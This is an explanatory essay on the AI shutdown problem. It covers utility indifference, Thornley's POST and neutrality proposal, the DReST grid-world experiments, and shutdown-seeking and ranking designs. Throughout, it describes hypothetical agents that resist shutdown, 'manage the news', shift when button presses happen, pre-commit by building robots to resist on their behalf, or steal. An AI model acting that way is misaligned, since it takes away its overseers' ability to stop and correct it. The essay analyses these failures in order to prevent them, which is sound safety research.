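Designers who can't tell which goal a system has learned would like it to accept shutdown whatever the goal is. The mug robot should leave its button alone whether it has learned to pursue clean mugs, clear desks or something nobody has thought of. Thornley describes this as a third line of defence, for cases where training has neither given a system the right goal nor made it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Researchers have made several proposals but haven't settled on an answer. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) sees real progress in the engineering work on systems that resist being stopped, but writes that this work "has stopped short of a robust solution".

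### Compensating a system for being switched off

Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010, and Soares and colleagues analysed it in *Corrigibility*. The aim is to make a press of the button neither good nor bad for the agent. In the earlier example, the mug robot valued a shift that someone cut short at 5 and a full shift at 50. A bonus of exactly 45 made the two equal, until one extra mug upset the balance. Utility indifference replaces the fixed bonus with one that adjusts to circumstances. If $U$ is the value of the shift when nobody presses the button and $P$ its value when somebody does, the bonus for a press is always $\theta=U-P$. With a chance $q$ of a press, an option is then worth

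$$q\,(P+\theta)+(1-q)\,U=U.$$

The chance of a press has dropped out of the calculation. If a meeting leaves one more mug to wash, $U$ and the bonus both rise by one, so the tie remains. Blocking the button means washing one fewer mug, so that option is worth 49 instead of 50 and the robot leaves the button alone.

But the robot now values every option as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it could spend the morning building a rack. It would then wash no mugs before noon instead of 5, but 60 by evening instead of 50. If there is a 90% chance that someone will switch it off at noon, it can expect to wash 9.5 mugs without the rack and 6 with it. The robot ignores that chance, compares 60 with 50, and builds the rack. Thornley makes this criticism of Armstrong's approach and also cites an older one from Soares and colleagues, who point out that such an agent has no incentive to preserve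 its ability to respond to a shutdown command. If the wire behind the button came loose, the robot would have no reason to fix it, because the repair would leave it time to wash one fewer mug.

Soares and colleagues also noticed a stranger incentive, which they call managing the news. Suppose half of all days bring 50 mugs and half bring none, and the robot always values a button press as much as the average shift without one. If people press the button on random days, that average is 25. If the robot arranges for somebody to press it on every empty day, only busy days run to the end, so the average rises to 50 and the bonus for a press rises with it. The robot therefore values the arrangement at 50, although it washes no more mugs than before.

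Goal misgeneralisation adds a more basic problem, because calculating the bonus requires knowing the agent's own values. A designer who wrote those values into a program can calculate it, but one who trained the robot and doesn't know whether it learned to wash mugs or to clear desks knows neither $U$ nor $P$. Armstrong's proposal specifies what the agent should value but not how to train an agent to value it.

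### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A POST-agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories that end in shutdown after the same length of time, but no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

As before, an agent prefers an option if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference between two options if it sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other. A mug robot that satisfies POST would reliably choose a short shift with 5 clean mugs over one with 4, and a full shift with 50 over one with 49. Offered a short shift with 5 or a full shift with 50, it would choose at random, even if the full shift's total rose to 500.

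This is how POST gets around Thornley's second theorem, which applies only to agents with complete preferences. The ties in that theorem are fragile, whereas the POST-agent's lack of preference survives improvements of any size. No scheme that gives each trajectory a single number can describe this. It would need $u(X)=u(Y)$ and $u(X)=u(Y^+)$ although $u(Y^+)>u(Y)$. Thornley argues that such preferences are nonetheless ordinary. He might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always take the chocolate chips over plain mint. (Raisins in the mint would settle the matter in favour of pistachio, so his indecision has limits that a POST-agent's does not.)

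One objection is that an agent which chooses lengths at random would also resist shutdown at random. Thornley replies that a capable agent in the real world hardly ever chooses a length. It chooses between gambles that leave every length possible and differ only in the odds. A competent agent shouldn't give any length a probability of zero, because no later evidence could then raise that probability, and the agent would be willing to bet everything it had against that length. Blocking the button might reduce the chance of a short shift from 90% to 10%, but not to zero.

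To explain how the agent chooses between such gambles, Thornley imagines a shop that gives away ice cream in whatever flavour a wheel lands on. If you would happily choose among the flavours at random, you wouldn't pay the owner a dollar to make the wheel favour pistachio. Thornley expects competent agents to behave the same way, partly because training would discourage anything else. For example, a coffee-fetching agent that bribed the barista to hand over the left of two identical cups would be wasting its user's money.

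Put together, these conditions imply what Thornley calls neutrality: the agent never pays a cost to shift probability from one length to another. More exactly, if two options leave the same lengths possible, and one is at least as good for every length and better for some, the agent reliably chooses that one. In the original shutdown example, preventing a press cost the robot one mug:

| If the shift turns out to be | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press |
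|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 4 |
| Full | 50 | 49 |

The robot leaves the button alone because it does better that way whether the shift is cut short (five rather than four) or runs in full (fifty rather than forty-nine). The only advantage of blocking the button is that it makes the full shift much more likely. An ordinary agent would have blocked it for that reason, but this robot ignores changes in the odds of each shift length when it chooses.

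The same comparison applies when the numbers count something other than mugs. Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip in a short run and 3 in a long one. If it resists, it makes 0 and 2, but the long run becomes far more likely, so resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average against 1.2. A neutral agent still allows shutdown, even though its goal is badly wrong.

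### Working towards a future it won't protect

Neutrality alone doesn't settle every choice. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now or $3 at the next step. Taking the $1 is better if someone shuts the agent down before the next step, and otherwise waiting is better, so neither option is better however long the agent runs. Yet an agent that could never wait for the larger sum would be useless.

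Thornley therefore proves a stronger result with the help of a few more conditions, such as transitivity. Write $u_\ell(X)$ for the expected value of option $X$ if the run lasts for length $\ell$. An ordinary agent that maximises expected value and a neutral agent of the stronger kind score $X$ as

$$\text{ordinary: }\sum_\ell p(\ell\mid X)\,u_\ell(X),\qquad \text{neutral: }\sum_\ell w_\ell\,u_\ell(X).$$

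The ordinary agent weights each length by how likely that length is *given that it chooses* $X$, whereas the neutral agent uses the same weights, $w_\ell$, whichever option it chooses. The neutral agent behaves like someone who is certain that nothing they do can change when they will die. Such a person would still save for next year if they expected to live that long, but would see no point in hiring bodyguards.

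With equal weights, the agent gives taking the dollar a score of $1+1=2$ and waiting a score of $0+3=3$, so it waits. Designers can also choose other weights by training the agent to be exactly indifferent between suitable pairs of gambles. If they give the mug robot weights of 0.9 for a short shift and 0.1 for a full one, leaving the button alone scores 9.5, the same as for the ordinary robot in the original example. Preventing a press scores

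$$0.9\times 4+0.1\times 49=8.5,$$

compared with 44.5 for the ordinary robot. Weights like these would also stop the robot from building the rack, which scores 6. That is an improvement on utility indifference, although fixed weights will be wrong whenever people become more or less likely to use the button than the designers expected.

### When a neutral agent might still interfere

The argument works only if interference has some disadvantage for the agent. If pressing its own button had none, the mug robot would do equally well for each length of shift whether it pressed the button or left it alone, and it would choose between the two at random. Thornley thinks interference will almost always take at least a little time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goal. Designers can add to the disadvantage, and even a weak and patchy learned aversion to resisting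 shutdown would help, though they couldn't rely on it alone.

A neutral agent might still interfere with shutdown as a side effect of pursuing its goal. For example, a paperclip agent might build its factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient place. It would leave the button alone if the button were somewhere else, so Thornley proposes having several independent ways of shutting the agent down. An agent might also build other agents that resist shutdown. If it simply copies itself, the copies will be neutral too. Building a capable agent that isn't neutral would probably require a separate training process, which people would be more likely to notice.

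A harder case arises when the agent can learn something about itself from having survived. Suppose the paperclip agent reasons that if it resists shutdown and is still running at the next step, it must be powerful, and that a powerful agent could make 10 paperclips. Resisting then yields 0 paperclips in a short run and 10 in a long one, while allowing shutdown yields 1 and 3. Neither option is better for every run length, but if the agent weights the two lengths equally, it resists, because resisting totals 10 paperclips and allowing shutdown totals 4.

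Thornley's main reply is that surviving after a feeble attempt to resist would be even better evidence of power. If a feeble attempt leaves enough resources for 11 paperclips, the agent will choose it over the serious one. In his example, the feeble attempt raises the agent's chance of surviving from 10% to 10.01%. This reply works only if the attempt that uses few resources is also ineffective. An agent that found a method that needed few resources and usually worked could resist successfully for the same reason. Thornley expects such cases to become less important as an agent learns more about its own abilities, since it would then learn little from surviving.

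### Money pumps and trades between days

An agent with incomplete preferences is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it with something it likes less than what it started with. Suppose you prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but have no preference between either of them and pistachio. You might swap the mint chocolate chip for pistachio, and then the pistachio for plain mint. An agent that foresaw such trades might complete its preferences to protect itself, and it could then come to care about when it shuts down.

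Thornley answers that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. Once it has given up the chocolate chips, it refuses plain mint. Some philosophers consider this irrational, because it makes today's choice depend on the past. Thornley doesn't need to refute them, since a designer only needs an agent that can behave this way.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, accepts that an agent which leaves its button alone and still does useful work must appear from its choices to have incomplete preferences. He doubts that they will stay incomplete in the relevant sense. An agent can leave the overall chance of shutdown exactly as it was and still change *when* shutdown happens. Suppose the mug robot expects one of these mixtures:

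| Outcome | Without interfering | After rearranging the presses |
|---|---|---|
| Full shift on a busy day | 10% | 40% |
| Full shift on a quiet day | 40% | 10% |
| Short shift | 50% | 50% |

The robot gets people to press the button on quiet days and stops them from pressing it on busy ones. This leaves the probability of each length unchanged but makes the robot's full shifts better on average. People still switch the robot off just as often, but they have lost control over when, which is what they wanted the button for.

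Thornley replies that such rearrangements use up resources. In most cases, resisting shutdown is already worse for the agent however long it runs before shutdown, and a plan made to avoid money pumps can create a preference where the agent had none but can't reverse one it already has. This reply works for an agent that decides what to do when someone is about to press the shutdown button. It is less convincing for an agent that commits itself in advance, and Thornley concedes that his agents have an incentive to manage the news in this way.

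His example is a money-making agent waiting for a coin toss. On one result, it expects to make nothing more before it shuts down. On the other, it could make another $3, but people will probably shut it down before then. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the second result comes up. This raises its expected earnings over the longer run from $2.50 to about $3.33 without lowering them over the shorter run, so the agent builds the robot if it is free, but not if it costs $1. If the agent gives the two runs equal weight, the break-even price is about 42 cents.

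Protection against this behaviour therefore depends on how many resources an agent must spend to commit itself in advance. Once the coin has landed, an agent that hasn't committed itself is back in the ordinary case and won't spend resources to resist shutdown. Thornley also argues that a neutral agent will commit itself in whichever way takes the fewest resources, which will tend to be an obvious one, because hiding takes effort and the agent won't spend extra to avoid being caught and shut down. But for a software agent, a short conditional script may be both easy to write and easy to overlook.

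The same feature of neutral agents violates independence, a standard principle of rational choice. Under independence, if you prefer one gamble to another, you should still prefer it when the same chance of a third gamble is mixed into both. Agents that violate independence are open to money pumps of their own, and might have a reason to alter their preferences until they cared about shutdown. Thornley expects such changes to be difficult, costly and usually easy to notice. Wentworth said he was reasonably optimistic that someone could overcome the problem, but warned that giving the agent a different rule for handling incomplete preferences wouldn't automatically solve it.

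### Training an agent to choose lengths at random

Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce fixed choices, because when an agent can see everything relevant about its situation, there is always a best policy that makes the same choice whenever the situation is the same. Designers have to hide something from the agent to get random choices.

Thornley and colleagues do this with a reward they call DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays a series of short runs in the same environment. Each run pays less if the agent has often chosen that length earlier in the series, but the agent can neither see nor remember which lengths it chose. In their experiments, a coin worth $c$ earned a reward of

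$$\lambda^{\,n-E/k}\,\frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1, $E$ is the number of runs so far in the series, $n$ is how many of them had the length the agent has now chosen, and $k$ is the number of lengths available. Dividing by $m$, the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, puts short and long runs on the same scale.

An example with $\lambda=0.9$ and a series of two runs shows why this rewards randomness. Suppose the agent always collects everything it can. The first run earns 1. The second earns $0.9^{0.5}\approx 0.95$ if it has the same length as the first and $0.9^{-0.5}\approx 1.05$ if it has the other length. The agent earns more when the lengths differ, but it can't deliberately alternate because it doesn't know which length it chose first. If it picks the long run with probability $p$ each time, the lengths differ with probability $2p(1-p)$,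 which is highest when $p$ is one half.

Two measures track the results. Neutrality is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the agent's choice of length, and usefulness is the share of the available coins that it collects, given the length it chose:

$$\text{Neutrality}=-\sum_\ell p(\ell)\log_2 p(\ell),\qquad \text{Usefulness}=\sum_\ell p(\ell)\,\frac{c(\ell)}{m(\ell)}.$$

An agent that chooses each of two lengths equally often has a neutrality of 1 bit. A 90/10 split gives about 0.47 bits, and always making the same choice gives 0. In the second formula, $c(\ell)$ is the expected value of the coins the agent collects in a run of length $\ell$, and $m(\ell)$ is the most it could have collected.

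In 2025, Thornley and colleagues tested DReST in nine small grid worlds. In the main one, a run ended after four moves unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. The agent could reach a coin worth 2 in a short run and a coin worth 3 in a long one. Agents with an ordinary reward learned to press the button almost every time and collect the 3. DReST agents pressed it about half the time, then collected the 3 if they had pressed it and the 2 if they hadn't. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents.

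The researchers also tested what happens when designers can't put the rewards for different lengths on the same scale. They stopped dividing by $m$ and made the coin in one length of run worth anything from a tenth to ten times as much as the coin in the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5, but a score of 0.5 corresponds to roughly an 89/11 split, so some of these agents may have favoured one length quite strongly. Thornley and colleagues argue that even a biased agent would be foolish to give up reward to make its favoured length more likely, since it could have simply chosen that length.

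These agents stored a separate set of choices for every position in their grid, so they never had to generalise to new positions. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) have since used the same kind of reward to train deep reinforcement-learning agents, which use neural networks, and that these also reached near-optimal neutrality and usefulness in grid worlds. This removes one important limitation, but agents in a grid with coins are still far simpler than a language model that can write code, read email and argue with its operator.

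### Is neutrality simple enough to carry over?

Thornley claims that training for POST largely avoids goal misgeneralisation. The agent doesn't have to learn the right goal, because it can have almost any preferences between runs of equal length and still leave its shutdown button alone. It does have to learn POST, but that is much simpler than an aversion to resisting shutdown. The reward is simple too, because a program can measure how long a run lasted and nobody has to recognise manipulation. When reporting the 2025 experiments, Thornley and colleagues are more cautious, calling the claim plausible and saying that future work should test it.

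The argument about the task seems right, since a mug robot that wrongly learned to clear desks can be just as neutral about how long it runs as one that learned to wash dirty mugs. But neutrality must also be learned, and several simple rules fit the training. In the grid worlds, the only way to lengthen a run was to step on a delay button, so "step on half of the delay buttons" earned the same reward as "have no preference about length". A robot that learned the first rule might treat buttons correctly and still hide the broken crockery that would have led someone to switch it off.

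An agent could also learn to value pressing the delay button for its own sake, as the agents in the keys-and-chests game came to value keys. In every long run, the agent presses the button before it reaches the coin, and the reward is the same whether it values the press itself or only the coin. This matters because Thornley's permissive rule has one exception, which is that the agent mustn't value acts of resistance for their own sake. If it does, resisting can be better whatever the length of the run, and neutrality then favours resisting.

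The length of a run is also harder to define outside a grid. The robot's run ends when it receives a shutdown signal, but an agent that operates through many copies on different computers has no single moment when everything stops. Perez points out that stopping such a system at one point may leave it running elsewhere. Designers would have to decide whether a run ends when the first copy stops, when the last one does, or when the task passes to a replacement, and the agent would have to learn the same answer. Obedience has a similar problem because "shut down" also has to be defined, so POST is no worse off than its rivals here, but its advantage in simplicity is smaller.

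DReST rewards an agent for choosing at random between run lengths that are freely available. Designers want an agent that also won't give anything up to make a longer run more likely. Thornley argues that the second behaviour follows from the first, because a competent agent wouldn't make a sacrifice to bias a choice it was willing to leave to chance. The agents in the 2025 experiments never faced that decision. Thornley and colleagues planned to test the argument by checking whether trained agents would give up coins early on to increase the chance of a longer run. A convincing test would use ways of delaying shutdown that look nothing like a button on a grid.

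Previous training may also get in the way. Brown and Young's agents kept much of an earlier preference through a second stage of training that no longer rewarded it. A developer who added DReST to a model that already tended to keep working would need to check that the tendency had gone, and random choices in the practice environment wouldn't be enough to show that.

Even so, POST requires less of training than the alternatives do. Alignment researchers often worry that designers must get a powerful system's goals right on the first attempt, because a system with the wrong goals won't let them try again. If POST works, the first attempt only has to produce neutrality, and people can correct the agent's other goals by shutting it down and retraining it.

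### What neutrality costs

Thorstad compares a neutral agent with a tax dodger who reasons that he will either go to jail for not paying his taxes or he won't, and that in either case he is better off keeping the money, so he shouldn't pay. The tax dodger ignores the fact that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, the neutral agent does as well as it can for each length of run but ignores the fact that it could have had a longer one.

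The loss from this neutrality has no upper limit. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers $N$. An ordinary agent takes the long run and collects $N$. A perfectly neutral agent takes each run half the time and collects $(N+1)/2$ on average, so it loses an average of 1 coin when $N$ is 3 and 500 when $N$ is 1,001. Its usefulness score is still 1, the maximum, because that measure compares it only with other agents whose runs lasted equally long. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the gap between this score and ordinary usefulness.

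Thornley discusses a similar case, in which someone declines to pay for protection of their parked car because paying seems worse whether or not a vandal smashes the windscreen. He replies that this person prefers paying and having an intact windscreen to not paying and having a smashed one. The POST-agent has no corresponding preference between a long run and a short one, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards. This is a good defence of the agent's consistency, but it doesn't answer Thorstad. His complaint is about the user, who may well have wanted the other 500 coins.

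Outside a grid, agents will rarely choose at random how long to run, so the loss will take a different form. Thornley gives the example of an agent that can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. Either way, it will earn another $100 if it is still running at the next step, which has a 99% chance of happening if it works and a 1% chance if it steals. Working therefore earns $100 on average, and stealing earns $3. The neutral agent still steals, because stealing earns more whether the run is short ($2 rather than $1) or long ($102 rather than $101).

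He replies that any method short of making agents do exactly what people want will sometimes produce choices that people dislike, that the thief still lets people shut it down, and that they can then retrain it to count theft as a loss, after which it works honestly. The last reply is persuasive for damage that people can notice and tolerate. But retraining doesn't return what the agent has already stolen, and if its first reckless act were a catastrophe, there might be nobody left to retrain it. The prospect of being shut down often gives an ordinary agent a reason to behave well, and neutrality removes that reason along with the incentive to resist shutdown.

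Some apparent drawbacks of neutrality are avoidable. A neutral robot can still have reason to stay out of traffic, because Thornley defines a run's length by when the agent receives a shutdown signal. Being run over would stop the robot working, but it wouldn't send that signal, so it wouldn't shorten the run. Suppose a litter-collecting robot knows that the signal will come at the fifth step. If it crosses a busy road at once, it has an even chance of collecting 4 pieces of litter or none, an average of 2. If it waits for a gap, it collects 3 for certain, so it waits. The mug robot could recharge its battery for the same reason.

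Thorstad calls the remaining drawback a safety tax. How much it matters depends on how likely systems are to resist shutdown. A company could limit it by using neutral agents for jobs where a system that refused to stop would be very dangerous, and ordinary agents where an early shutdown would mostly waste money.

### Wanting shutdown, or ranking it first

Instead of making the agent neutral about shutdown, designers could make shutdown its final goal, an idea Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson develop in *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025). The agent would do useful work to get people to switch it off. The mug robot would wash every mug in the building so that someone would press the shutdown button at the end of the day.

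A robot that wants to be off should end up off if it misbehaves, whereas one that wants clear desks may keep going. But the robot that wants to be off will do its work only if that is the easiest way to get shut down. Washing the mugs takes all day, and smashing a few might bring someone to the button in five minutes. Soares and colleagues saw this danger in any agent that values shutdown too highly. Its operators could refuse to switch it off when it misbehaves, but that is the situation they wanted a shutdown button for. Making an agent want shutdown looks better if the agent can easily switch itself off whenever it becomes dangerous but not before, and designers would have to know how to build that.

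A shutdown-seeking design also depends heavily on the agent learning one particular goal, even if it is a fairly simple one. If practice sessions always ended when the robot's screen went dark, the robot might have learned to seek a dark screen instead of shutdown. A POST-agent, by contrast, can have almost any goal within each length of run.

Another possibility is to rank shutdown above every task, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their second. The robot would compare options by whether they respect a shutdown order, and consider mugs only to break ties. No number of mugs could then outweigh a shutdown order, whereas the mugs in a larger building outweighed the 40-point penalty for blocking the button.

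An absolute ranking causes trouble when the robot is uncertain. If "make sure the button works" comes first, the robot could spend all day checking the wire instead of washing, because each check makes a failure slightly less likely and even a tiny improvement outranks the washing. Designers could tell it to ignore differences below some threshold, but small risks, each below the threshold, could add up to a large one. They could instead apply the ranking only to plain disobedience, such as continuing after an order to stop. The robot could then do the washing, but the ranking wouldn't prevent it from reducing the chance that anyone gives the order.

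The robot would also have to learn this ranking in training, which can't easily distinguish always putting shutdown first from valuing it highly. Suppose the largest practice building has 500 mugs. A robot that ranks shutdown above everything and a robot that counts disobedience as a loss of 1,000 mugs will both stop every time and earn the same rewards. They would behave differently only in a building where a robot could gain more than 1,000 mugs by disobeying.
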